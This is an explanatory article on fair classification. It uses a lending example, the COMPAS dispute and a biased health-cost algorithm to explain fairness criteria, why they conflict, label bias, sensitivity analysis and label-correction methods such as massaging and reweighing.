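# Making classifiers fair by changing their labels, features or model class: what is guaranteed and when it fails

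## What does a fairness-aware intervention change?

A classifier is a rule that sorts cases into two kinds using what is known about them. Banks use classifiers to decide on loan applications, courts to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and hospitals to select patients for extra care. Many of these rules come from supervised learning, in which a program searches for a rule that would have got most past cases with known outcomes right. Such a rule may approve far more men than women, or make more mistakes about one race than another, even when the program was not told anyone's sex or race. Fair classification is the branch of machine learning concerned with measuring and reducing these differences between groups. A fairness-aware intervention is any change to how a classifier is made that is intended to reduce them.

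### One lender, two groups

A lender, for example, has features X for each applicant, such as income, existing debts and payment history. Each applicant also belongs to a group Z, defined by a protected attribute such as sex or race. The label Y is the recorded outcome, 1 for a loan repaid and 0 for a default. The lender knows X, Z and Y for past borrowers. For a new applicant, it knows X and perhaps Z, and has to predict Y.

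Lenders usually predict whether an applicant will repay from a score, Pr[Y = 1 | X = x], which is the share of people with features x who repay. If 70 of every 100 applicants with a certain income and history repay, each of them scores 0.7. The lender sets a threshold and lends to everyone above it. Lending to a person who scores 0.7 is a mistake with probability 0.3, and refusing is a mistake with probability 0.7, so a lender who wants as few mistakes as possible lends whenever the score exceeds 0.5. Applying this threshold to the true score gives the Bayes-optimal classifier, which means no other rule that uses the same features has a lower error on that population. Real lenders can only approximate it, because they must estimate the score from a limited sample. The 0.5 threshold is also appropriate only when both kinds of mistake cost the same. The textbook chapter *Classification* gives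 the example of a lender that loses six times as much on a default as it earns on a good loan, and so should approve only applicants who score above 6/7, or about 0.86.

Suppose the lender has approved or refused 200 applicants from each of two groups, and we later learn whether each applicant repaid or would have repaid. In practice, nobody learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid, which is a serious gap in most lending data. The numbers are invented.

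| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 128 | 80 |
| Would repay, refused | 32 | 20 |
| Would default, approved | 8 | 20 |
| Would default, refused | 32 | 80 |

Prevalence is the share of a group whose label is positive. It is 80% in group A (160 of 200) and 50% in group B (100 of 200). The selection rate is the share of a group that receives the positive decision, here the loan. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of repayers who get a loan, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of defaulters who get one. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of approved applicants who repay. Each common fairness criterion requires one or two of these rates to be equal across groups.

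| Criterion | What must be equal | Group A | Group B | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Selection rate | 136/200 = 68% | 100/200 = 50% | No |
| Equal opportunity | TPR | 128/160 = 80% | 80/100 = 80% | Yes |
| Equalised odds | TPR and FPR | 80% and 8/40 = 20% | 80% and 20/100 = 20% | Yes |
| Predictive parity | PPV | 128/136 = 94% | 80/100 = 80% | No |

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed equal opportunity and equalised odds in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* because they were dissatisfied with demographic parity, which requires equal selection rates but does not constrain who is selected within each group. A lender could satisfy demographic parity by choosing carefully in group A and lending at random in group B, as long as it approved the same share of each. A lender who foresaw every outcome would violate demographic parity, since it would approve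 the 80% of group A and 50% of group B who will repay, but it would satisfy equalised odds. Equal opportunity is weaker than equalised odds because it only requires that people who will repay have the same chance of a loan in each group, whatever happens to those who will not.

Equalised odds also has critics. Where prevalence differs, an optimal classifier will generally have different error rates in different groups, so equalising them makes decisions in some group worse than they need to be. *Classification* answers that unequal error rates show who is harmed by the lender's mistakes, and that measuring them gives the lender a reason to collect better data on the people it judges badly. This seems a fair answer, but it relies heavily on the recorded label Y. Every criterion in the table except demographic parity treats that label as the truth, and if the labels are skewed against one group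 (label bias), equal error rates are much weaker evidence of fairness.

Few people insist on exact equality. *Classification with Fairness Constraints* (Celis, Huang and colleagues, 2018) uses a relaxed version, the tau-rule, which requires the lowest group's value for any one of the rates, divided by the highest group's, to be at least tau, a number between 0 and 1. For selection rates, which the paper calls statistical rates, the lender's ratio is 50/68, or 0.74. This is below tau = 0.8, the "80% rule", which comes from US employment regulation. The Code of Federal Regulations (2024) generally treats a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's as a sign of adverse impact. Nine more loans in group B would raise the lender's ratio to at least 0.8, whether or not those nine people repay. The rule's legal status may be changing. In October 2026, Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw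 Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that a proposal to rescind decades-old guidelines on unintended discrimination in hiring had reached the White House for review.

### Why the criteria collide

The lender passes equalised odds and fails predictive parity, and no cleverer choice of numbers would have avoided this. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that a single identity ties the rates together. With p for prevalence, it reads:

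FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

In group A, the PPV is exactly 16/17, so the right-hand side is 4 × 1/16 × 0.8, or the 20% in the table. In group B, the first factor is 1 instead of 4. For group B to keep its true positive rate of 80% and reach group A's PPV, its false positive rate must be 1 × 1/16 × 0.8, or 5%. The lender may then approve only 5 of the 100 defaulters in group B, instead of the 20 it approves now.

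If it manages that, predictive parity and equal opportunity both hold, but equalised odds fails and the ratio of selection rates drops from 0.74 to 0.63. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) makes the general point that equal opportunity and predictive parity can both hold at unequal prevalence, but only with a gap in false positive rates. A stricter threshold for group B would not be enough to achieve this, because it would normally turn away repayers along with defaulters. The lender would need better information about the people in group B.

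Chouldechova was explaining a real dispute. Journalists at ProPublica had examined COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants on their risk of reoffending, and found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to carry a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the company behind the tool, replied that COMPAS satisfied predictive parity. Both had their figures right. In the data, from Broward County in Florida, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, which makes p/(1 − p) about 1.04 for one group and 0.64 for the other. With equal PPV and equal true positive rates, the false positive rate for black defendants would have to be about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. The actual gap was wider because the tool also flagged a larger share of the black defendants who did reoffend. (The "positive" outcome here is the bad one, the reverse of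 the lending example. This switch causes a good deal of confusion in the literature.)

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores. They ask for calibration within each group, so that 70% of the people who score 0.7 turn out positive whichever group they belong to. They also ask that repayers have the same average score in both groups, and that defaulters do too. The lender's numbers are enough to follow the proof. Let r be the average score of repayers and d the average score of defaulters. Calibration implies that the scores in a group add up to the number of repayers in it, so:

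Group A: 160r + 40d = 160

Group B: 100r + 100d = 100

The only solution is r = 1 and d = 0, which is perfect prediction. If prevalence were the same in both groups, the two equations would describe the same line and have other solutions. The theorem applies to any way of assigning scores, including human judgement. Even if the three conditions hold only approximately, prediction must be nearly perfect or prevalence nearly equal.

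*Classification* makes explicit a small exception for yes-or-no decisions. Equalised odds and equal PPV conflict only when there are some false positives and some true positives. A lender that approved 80% of repayers in each group and no defaulters would satisfy both criteria, despite wrongly refusing the other 20% of repayers. But the share of refused applicants who would have repaid would differ between the groups, at 32 of 72 in group A and 20 of 120 in group B. Kleinberg and colleagues' calibration condition rules out this exception because it applies to refused applicants as well as approved ones.

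Demographic parity and equalised odds also conflict. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, write a group's selection rate as p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR, where p is the group's prevalence. If two groups share a TPR and an FPR but differ in prevalence, their selection rates differ by the gap in prevalence times (TPR − FPR). For the lender that is 0.3 × 0.6, the 18-point difference between 68% and 50%. The difference disappears only if TPR equals FPR, in which case loan decisions are unrelated to who repays. Someone therefore has to choose which criterion to meet, a choice that can't be derived from the mathematics.

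### Three places to intervene

The counts show which criteria fail but not why. Hardt and colleagues constructed two situations with the same joint distribution of label, group and score, so any criterion that depends only on this distribution gives the same result for both. In the first, the most accurate score uses group membership itself or a proxy for it, such as the language an applicant speaks at home. In the second, it uses only something like wealth, which is directly relevant to repayment and happens to differ between groups. Many people would object to the first score but not the second. Deciding what to change therefore requires knowing how the label was recorded and what the features measure, which the table doesn't show.

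The lender can change the label, since "default" can be defined in more than one way. *Classification* analyses US Federal Reserve data in which a person counts as a poor risk if, within a set period, they fell 90 days or more behind on any account or acquired a new collection account or public record item. A lender might prefer to predict default on its own loan only, or the amount of money it stands to lose. Changing the label changes what counts as a true or false positive, but leaves the features and the set of rules that the training program may choose from as they were.

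An intervention can instead change the features, for example by dropping the postcode, adding a record of rent payments, or transforming X so that it carries less information about Z. The label and the model class stay fixed. The score Pr[Y = 1 | X] depends on what X contains, so changing the features changes the score and therefore the Bayes-optimal classifier. Deleting the protected attribute often achieves little, because the remaining features may together reveal the group.

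The third option changes the model class, the set of classifiers that training can choose from, and leaves the data unchanged. Celis and colleagues write the lender's problem as minimising the error Pr[f ≠ Y] over all classifiers f in the class. A fairness constraint removes every f that breaks the tau-rule, and training then looks for the most accurate remaining classifier. Celis and colleagues also distinguish a group-blind class, whose classifiers use only X, from a group-aware class, whose classifiers may use both X and Z. The group-aware class contains every group-blind classifier, so under the same constraint its best classifier is at least as accurate as the best group-blind one. But that classifier may treat two applicants with identical features differently because of their group, which lawyers call disparate treatment.

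Access to Z could equally be treated as a question of features, but treating it as a question of model class separates two uses of Z. A lender can use group records during training to check the constraint and still produce a rule that doesn't take a new applicant's group as input. Changes made after training are also changes to the model class. Hardt and colleagues leave the trained score unchanged and choose only among rules that depend on the score and the group, for instance by setting a separate threshold for each group.

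### What a guarantee consists of

Many of these methods come with theorems about fairness. Readers can easily overlook which quantity a theorem concerns (such as the error or a ratio of selection rates), which distribution of people it refers to, and which assumptions it rests on.

A theorem of Hardt and colleagues bounds the expected loss of a classifier that satisfies equalised odds, where the expectation is over the joint distribution of X, Z and Y. A lender that starts from an imperfect score can still build such a classifier, with a loss that exceeds the lowest achievable by any equalised-odds classifier by at most 2√2 times a certain distance. This distance is the largest gap, over all thresholds and over repayers and defaulters in each group, between how often the imperfect score and the Bayes-optimal score exceed the threshold. The theorem assumes a bounded loss and exact knowledge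 of the joint distribution of score, group and label, so it doesn't account for sampling error. That error matters for the lender in the example, because group A has only 40 defaulters and approving one more or one fewer of them changes the group's false positive rate by 2.5 percentage points. Next year's applicants may also differ from the people in the training data, in which case the guarantee may not hold for them.

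## What happens when a different outcome is predicted?

The best-documented case of a badly chosen label comes from American healthcare. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a commercial algorithm that health systems used to choose patients for "high-risk care management" programmes, which give people with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. By industry estimates at the time, such tools scored about 200 million people in the United States each year.

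### A health algorithm that predicted cost

The researchers obtained the algorithm's inputs, its scores and the patients' later outcomes from a large academic hospital. Such access is rare for a commercial product. Their main sample, from 2013 to 2015, consisted of 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white, all with insurance. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, to produce a risk score for the following year. It did not use race. The hospital automatically identified patients scoring above the 97th percentile for the programme, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

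The programme was meant for people with the greatest health needs, but the label used total medical spending in the following year as a proxy for need. The score predicted spending about equally well for Black and white patients, so an auditor who checked it against spending would have found little wrong. At the median score, spending in the following year was $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

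But Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. They also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia.

This is because health providers spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. The gap was $1,801 a year between patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 between patients with the same specific conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest possible causes such as poor transport, competing demands from work and childcare, discrimination, and mistrust of doctors, but their data do not separate them.

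Accurate cost predictions understate Black patients' need. As an invented example, suppose each chronic condition adds $3,000 a year to a white patient's costs, and a Black patient with the same conditions costs $1,800 less. A predicted cost of $12,000 then corresponds to 4 conditions in a white patient and 4.6 in a Black patient. More data or a better training procedure would not close this gap, because both cost predictions are correct.

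Leaving race out of the features did not prevent the problem. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) found in experiments that label bias did more harm when the features revealed people's group more clearly. On two datasets whose features revealed little about the group, even the maximum label bias did not significantly change the measured unfairness.

To estimate how much the gap mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a programme without it. They replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the Black and white patients at the threshold were equally ill. At the 97th percentile, this raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used the patients' actual conditions, which no algorithm could predict exactly a year ahead, so a retrained algorithm is unlikely to reach 46.5%.

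Demographic parity would have been a poor criterion here. Black patients made up about 12% of the sample and 17.7% of those selected, so their selection rate was already about 1.6 times that of white patients. They were also sicker, averaging 1.9 active conditions compared with 1.2 for white patients. Enforcing the 80% rule on selection rates would have required removing some Black patients from the programme or adding white patients with lower scores.

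### Three labels for the same patients

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models that differed only in their label. None used race as a feature. The first predicted total cost, the second avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year. The researchers trained the models on two thirds of the patients and tested them on the rest. The table describes the patients whom each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

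| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on its own label, but none did badly on the others. The patients ranked highest-risk by the model trained on chronic conditions accounted for 18.2% of avoidable costs, compared with 18.7% for the model trained on total cost. A hospital that wanted to prevent emergencies would therefore have lost very little by switching from total cost to chronic conditions, and the Black share of its highest-risk group would have nearly doubled.

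Doctors had a say in who enrolled, so they could in principle have corrected the scores, but they did so only slightly. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random within each band of scores, at the actual enrolment rates, would have given 18.3%. Picking those with the worst predicted health within each band would have given 26.9%.

When the researchers contacted the algorithm's manufacturer, it repeated their analysis on a national dataset of 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same risk scores, which was the measure of bias. The researchers and the manufacturer then replaced the cost label with an index that combined predictions of health and cost, keeping the sample, features and training process the same. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. (A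 Chicago Booth article gives 86%, but the paper's counts work out at 84%.) This figure measures the drop in excess illness at a given score, not the change in the share of Black patients selected.

A more recent audit suggests that part of the original problem affected both groups. Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, used a public synthetic version of the data and converted the cost-based score into a prediction of illness. They detected no error overall. But when they grouped patients by the features that predict illness, the score underestimated illness in the sickest third of patient records and overestimated it elsewhere. Black patients were over-represented in that third, and a gap between Black and white patients remained within it. Comparing only the two groups' averages would have combined these two effects.

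### What a better label can promise

No theorem guaranteed the 84% reduction. Training a model on chronic conditions makes it better at predicting recorded chronic conditions, but doesn't limit how much selection rates or error rates differ between groups. A new label helps only as far as it tracks the intended quantity, and it must track that quantity about equally well in each group.

Chronic conditions are probably a much better measure of need than cost, but a condition enters the records only after a doctor diagnoses it, so people who rarely see a doctor may look healthier than they are. The laboratory results measure severity more directly, but they too exist only for people who had the tests. Need is also a stand-in for benefit. The hospital wanted to enrol the patients who would benefit most, and the programme's designers assumed that these were the patients with the greatest needs.

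One way to check a proposed label is to see whether it predicts other related outcomes, which *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) calls a test of predictive validity. Health cost would have passed this test, because the three models in the table predicted each other's outcomes reasonably well. But the models selected very different shares of Black patients, so the test needs to be run separately for each group.

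*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) recommends checking whether a conclusion holds across several proxy labels, such as rearrest and failure to appear in court. Disagreement between labels is a useful warning, but agreement is weaker evidence because the same distortion may affect all of them. For example, poor access to care could lower both a patient's costs and their number of recorded diagnoses.

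Comparing labels doesn't always take much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) tested a method called AEquity on Obermeyer and colleagues' three labels and reports that a racially balanced sample of 1,024 patients, or 3% of the available data, was enough to identify the least biased one. But such methods can only choose among labels already recorded.

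### Should the label come first?

Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that developers can and should fix label bias by changing the labels. They see no need for new statistical techniques, such as removing the correlation between the features and race. Chicago Booth's *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (2021) similarly advises developers to write down, before touching the data, what an ideal algorithm would predict.

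The hospital case supports this order of work. Requiring the scores to be equally well calibrated for cost would have changed almost nothing, because they already were. The usual advice to give a model as much information as possible can also fail when labels are biased. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) showed that an extra feature can improve prediction of the label while worsening prediction of the true outcome.

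Fixing the label first assumes that people can agree on what it should measure. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, doubt that there is usually a single right answer. They drew on six months of fieldwork with a corporate data science team and followed a project for a company they call CarCorp, which sold car dealers the details of people with poor or limited credit who wanted a car loan. A manager wanted to improve the "quality" of these leads, and the team had to turn that into something a model could predict.

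The business staff first defined a good lead as someone a particular dealer would finance. Few dealers shared their decisions, so the team turned to credit scores instead. Market research suggested that a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chances of getting financed, so the team eventually defined lead quality as a score above 500. CarCorp had scores, even approximate ones, for only about 10% of its leads, and the models did little better than chance at separating people near the threshold. The company halted the project after two months without progress.

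Choosing whether to predict dealers' decisions or credit scores was also a choice about fairness. A model that predicted dealers' decisions would have given most people some chance of being matched with a willing dealer, but it would have repeated the dealers' past preferences. Predicting scores above 500 would have shut out everyone below 500, though it might have led dealers to consider people they would once have turned away. Passi and Barocas argue that the better label depends on whether one cares more about access to loans or about correcting dealers' biases. The team never explicitly debated this, and cost and the available data largely determined which label it used.

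This is a good reason to be open about the choice of label, but it doesn't make all labels equally defensible. The hospital's programme had a stated purpose, and the health measures in its records showed that cost was a poor proxy for that purpose. Even so, someone had to decide how to weight health against cost in the combined index, and hospital managers and patients might reasonably disagree about that.

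### When the test uses the same bad label

Developers usually test a model on data labelled the same way as the training data. Passi and Barocas point out that if both sets of labels are wrong in the same way, the test cannot reveal the model's mistakes. A model may then pass a fairness test because it has learned the bias in the labels.

Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, demonstrated this with images. In segmentation, a model marks which pixels of an image belong to an object, and the label is a correct outline of that object, called a mask. They used CelebAMask-HQ, a collection of 30,000 face images with masks, and shrank the masks on a chosen share of the women's images but none of the men's. They scored the model by dividing the area shared by its mask and the reference mask by the total area the two covered.

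The researchers had kept the original masks, so they could measure both the observed gap between men and women, using the corrupted masks, and the true gap, using the originals. A developer would normally have only the corrupted masks.

| Share of women's masks corrupted | Observed gap | True gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11.4% | 5.5% |
| 75% | 10.0% | 17.0% |

A developer who saw only the observed gap would have concluded that the model was becoming slightly fairer, when the true gap had tripled. Once most of the women's masks were too small, the model probably learned to draw small masks for women, so its masks matched the corrupted labels more often. Parikh and colleagues call this the "biased ruler effect". The observed gap was too large at 50% corruption and too small at 75%, so a developer couldn't correct it by always adjusting in the same direction.

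Fairness penalties during training did not help on these images. At 50% corruption, the true gap was 5.5 points without the penalties and 5.6 to 5.8 points with them. The same penalties did narrow the gaps somewhat on the study's cell and skin-lesion images.

Parikh and colleagues also tried to detect the bad masks without using the originals, by looking for places where a model confidently disagreed with its labels. As they raised the corrupted share of women's masks from zero to 50%, the rate of suspected errors for women rose from 3.1% to 15.0%. The warning signs weakened when they corrupted every woman's mask, because the model had learned the error too. Detection of this kind therefore works worst where the bias is most complete. (Some methods go further and correct the labels automatically, without collecting new ones.)

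### How wrong would the labels have to be?

Some outcomes cannot be observed. Courts want to know whether a defendant will commit another crime, but their records show only whether the police arrested them again. The difference between reoffending and rearrest matters most for minor offences. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) cites surveys in which white Americans were at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, although Black Americans were more than twice as likely to be arrested for drug offences. For violent crime, the limited evidence suggests that unequal policing is not a major factor in arrests.

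Fogliato and colleagues proposed a sensitivity analysis, which measures how far a conclusion could change if the labels were wrong by a given amount. In the earlier lender example, 100 of the 200 applicants in group B count as defaulters, and the lender approved 20 of them. Suppose the records are wrong about 10 of these 100 people, who repaid or would have repaid. Nobody knows which 10, so the extreme possibilities are that the lender approved all of them or refused all of them.

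| Group B | On the records | If all 10 were approved | If all 10 were refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 90/110 = 82% | 80/110 = 73% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 10/90 = 11% | 20/90 = 22% |
| Positive predictive value | 80% | 90/100 = 90% | 80/100 = 80% |

Fogliato and colleagues' theorem gives these limits in general. Let α be the share of a group with a positive true outcome but a negative label (here 10/200 = 0.05), u the share that the model approved with a negative label (0.10), and v the share that it refused with a negative label (0.40). The false positive rate measured against true outcomes then lies between (u − α)/(u + v − α) and u/(u + v − α). The lender satisfied equalised odds on the recorded labels, but if 5% of group B's labels are wrong, the groups' false positive rates on true outcomes could differ by 9 percentage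 points.

Fogliato and colleagues applied this to COMPAS, the reoffending score at the centre of the dispute between ProPublica and Northpointe. Defenders of the score often argued that its unequal error rates merely reflected different rates of reoffending. The researchers therefore supposed that the true rates were equal, and that an extra 12% of white defendants had reoffended without being caught. For simplicity, they also assumed that there were no false arrests and that the records for Black defendants were accurate.

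With equal reoffending, the gaps were larger than in the arrest data for most ways of dividing the uncaught white offenders between high-risk and low-risk ratings. At the chosen threshold, no division equalized both the false positive and false negative rates across groups. These results undermine the claim that equal reoffending would have removed the gaps, but they don't establish how large the true gaps are, because the 12% was an assumption.

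In *The Fragility of Fairness*, Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024) turned this into a more general method, causal sensitivity analysis. An analyst starts with a causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which others. For example, the graph might show that the recorded label depends on both the true outcome and the protected attribute. The analyst then sets a limit δ on how often the recorded label may differ from the true outcome, and adds any other assumptions, such as no false arrests. A program searches all the causal models that fit the graph, the data and these assumptions, and finds the lowest and highest values the fairness measure could take. Repeating this with larger values of δ shows how large δ can get before the measure stops being informative.

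The method needs only each person's group, recorded label and predicted label, so an outside auditor could use it without seeing the model's features. It reproduced Fogliato and colleagues' COMPAS limits exactly. Fawkes and colleagues found that one assumption, that errors in the labels did not depend directly on the features, shrank the range for the false negative rate to a single value. If that assumption is wrong, the precise answer is misleading, so they advise analysts to start with as few assumptions as possible and see what each added one changes.

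Fawkes and colleagues also examined 14 datasets commonly used to test fair classifiers, and judged that 69% of them had proxy labels. Small amounts of bias often made a fairness result uninformative. For a model trained to satisfy equalised odds on the Adult dataset, the worst-case violation was the largest possible when they allowed up to 5% of labels to be wrong and up to 5% of the population to be missing from the data.

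Predictive parity was the most fragile criterion in their tests, and demographic parity was the most robust. The latter is unsurprising because selection rates do not depend on the label, as the lender's table shows. But this robustness is a weak reason to choose demographic parity, because the hospital could have measured its selection rates perfectly and still have drawn the wrong conclusion about which patients were missing out.

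Sensitivity analysis is only a partial answer, because someone still has to decide what value of δ is realistic. For health needs, a hospital could estimate δ by assessing a sample of patients in detail and comparing the results with its records. Unreported crimes have no equivalent check, so the analyst has to rely on surveys or on assumptions that others may dispute.

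## Can biased training labels be corrected without new ones?

Collecting better labels is sometimes impossible. An employer who wants a classifier to learn from past hiring decisions can't go back and interview the rejected applicants again. Several methods therefore change some of the existing labels or give some people more weight in training. All of them rely on an assumption about what the correct labels would look like, because this can't be determined from the recorded ones.

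### Massaging

Suppose managers rated 100 men and 100 women for a job, and judged 60 of the men and 30 of the women suitable. (These numbers are invented.) The employer suspects that the managers undervalued women, and doesn't want a classifier to learn the same habit. Kamiran and Calders (2012), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, proposed a procedure they call massaging:

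1. Train an ordinary classifier on the recorded labels and use it to score everyone's chance of a positive label.
2. List the women with negative labels, highest score first.
3. List the men with positive labels, lowest score first.
4. Change the first M women to positive and the first M men to negative.
5. Train the final classifier on the edited data.

M is the gap between the groups' positive rates, multiplied by the sizes of both groups and divided by the total number of people. Here, M is 0.3 × 100 × 100 / 200 = 15. Changing 15 labels in each direction leaves 45 men and 45 women with positive labels. The total stays at 90, which matters if the employer has a fixed number of jobs. Kamiran and Calders proved that fewer changes cannot close the gap while keeping the total the same. They change the labels of borderline people because this should reduce accuracy the least.

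The first step is the weak point, because the scores come from a classifier trained on the suspect labels. If the managers were especially harsh on women with engineering degrees, the classifier will give those women low scores, and massaging will leave their labels unchanged even though those labels are the most likely to be wrong.

Massaging can also widen a gap between groups other than the ones it is meant to equalize. In Kamiran and Calders's example of ten job applicants, four of five men and two of five women have positive labels. One swap equalizes the rates for men and women by promoting a native woman who scored 40% and demoting a non-native man who scored 69%. But he was the only non-native applicant with a positive label, so the number of natives with positive labels rises from five of six to all six, while the number of non-natives falls from one of four to none.

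### Reweighing

Kamiran and Calders's second method, reweighing, changes how much each person counts in training and keeps the labels as they are. A person's weight is the share of people who would have their combination of group and label if group and label were unrelated, divided by the share who actually have it. Women make up half the applicants and 45% of all applicants have positive labels, so 22.5% of applicants would be women with positive labels if the two were unrelated. The actual share is 15%, so each of them gets a weight of 1.5.

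| | People | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, positive | 60 | 0.75 | 45 |
| Men, negative | 40 | 1.375 | 55 |
| Women, positive | 30 | 1.5 | 45 |
| Women, negative | 70 | 0.786 | 55 |

Reweighing needs no ranking, so it avoids the circularity of massaging. For training programs that can't use weights, Kamiran and Calders duplicate some people's records and drop others until the four groups reach their weighted totals.

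### Parity in the data is not parity in the classifier

Both methods guarantee demographic parity in the edited training data, apart from rounding, but not in the predictions of a classifier trained on that data. Kamiran and Calders call it only "likely" that the predictions will be less discriminatory too, and the documentation of AIF360, a software toolkit that includes reweighing, describes the aim as "fairness before classification".

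Even when the edited labels have the same positive rate in each group, a classifier can select the groups at different rates because it turns probabilities into yes-or-no decisions. Suppose 45% of men and 45% of women have positive labels after editing. Given their features, half of the men have an 80% chance of a positive label and the other half have a 10% chance. The features don't help predict women's labels, so every woman has a 45% chance. A classifier that selects people whose chance is above 50% will select half of the men and none of the women.

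Milder versions of this occur in real data. Celis, Keswani and Vishnoi (2019), in *Data preprocessing to mitigate bias*, applied reweighing to the Adult dataset, US census records used to predict who earns more than $50,000. The ratio of women's to men's positive rates was 0.97 in the reweighed data but 0.85 in the decisions of a classifier trained on them. Kehrenberg, Chen and Quadrianto (2018), in *Tuning Fairness by Marginalizing Latent Target Labels*, also used reweighing on Adult and got a ratio of 0.64, which would fail the 80% rule. They gave the classifier more features, which may have helped it tell men from women, but the setups also differed in other ways.

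The effect also depends on the learning program. In Kamiran and Calders's tests on Adult, a decision tree trained on the original data selected men 16.5 percentage points more often than women. A version of their resampling that duplicates and removes borderline people cut the gap to 3.3 points and lowered accuracy from 86.1% to 84.3%. Massaging worked best with programs that react strongly to individual labels. With a classifier that takes a vote among the most similar people in the training data, including more neighbours in the vote raised both accuracy and the gap, presumably because neighbours with unedited labels outvoted those with edited ones.

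Equalising positive rates may not be a correction at all. If the earlier lender's records are right that 80% of one group and 50% of the other repaid, massaging would make 60 of the 400 labels wrong. In *Handling Conditional Discrimination*, Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders criticise existing methods for removing the whole gap even when a feature such as education level explains part of it. Equalising rates can also make biased labels worse. With the health algorithm, it would probably have taken some "high cost" labels away from Black patients, who needed more of them.

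### A model of how the labels went wrong

Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, begin with the managers. They assume that there is an unbiased label function, y_true(x), which gives the correct probability of a positive label for someone with features x and which satisfies a chosen fairness criterion. The recorded labels come from a different function, y_bias(x). The managers try to be accurate but have a bias of a certain size, so y_bias is the closest function to y_true that has that much bias. Formally, it is the function ŷ that minimises

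E[KL(ŷ(x) ‖ y_true(x))] subject to E[ŷ(x) · c(x)] = ε

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The function c encodes the criterion. For demographic parity, the left side of the constraint is a group's positive rate minus the overall rate, and ε is the size of the bias. Each group has one such constraint.

The solution has a simple form:

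y_true(y | x) ∝ y_bias(y | x) × exp(Σ λₖ cₖ(x, y))

Each λ measures how strongly the labels must be corrected for one group. Under demographic parity with two separate groups, the formula means that, within each group, the bias multiplied everyone's odds of a positive label by the same factor. Suppose undoing the bias against women means multiplying their odds by 1.9. A woman whose recorded probability is 0.3 has odds of 3 to 7. Her corrected odds are 5.7 to 7, or a probability of about 0.45.

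The employer can make this correction by weighting the labels. If the factor for a group is e^λ, its positive labels get weight e^λ/(1 + e^λ) and its negative labels get 1/(1 + e^λ). A factor of 1.9 gives weights of 0.66 and 0.34. Reweighing gave women's positive and negative labels weights of 1.5 and 0.786, which have the same ratio of 1.9. The main difference is that Kamiran and Calders calculate the factor from the label counts, while Jiang and Nachum adjust it until the classifier's decisions are fair.

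Jiang and Nachum's algorithm starts with λ = 0 for every group and trains a classifier. It measures how far each group's selection rate is from the overall rate, then raises λ for groups below the overall rate and lowers it for groups above. It then recalculates the weights and trains again. They ran 100 rounds in their experiments.

Their main theorem states that, with the correct weights, training on the biased labels is equivalent to training on the true labels for a population with a different mix of features. This holds because, for any x, the weight times y_bias equals y_true times a quantity φ(x) that doesn't depend on the label, so φ(x) only changes how much people with features x count. In the example, women with a recorded probability of 0.9 count about 1.4 times as much as women with 0.3. A flexible classifier can still fit both groups correctly, but a simple one may favour the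 women who count more.

A second theorem covers flexible classifiers. If the true and biased probabilities change smoothly with the features, then with high probability the expected squared difference between the classifier and y_true is at most a constant times n^(−1/(4+2D)), where n is the number of training examples and D the number of features. This bound shrinks slowly as n grows. With 10 features the exponent is −1/24, so halving the bound takes 2²⁴, or about 17 million, times as much data. The rate improves if the features vary in fewer than D dimensions.

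Both theorems assume the correct λ is known, and Jiang and Nachum don't prove that their algorithm finds it. The algorithm searches for values that make the classifier fair. These are correct only if the true labels are fair by the same criterion. If a smaller share of the women who applied than of the men really were suitable, the algorithm would still raise the women's λ until the selection rates matched. Equal opportunity is harder still, because it refers to people whose true label is positive. Nobody knows who they are, so Jiang and Nachum use the recorded labels.

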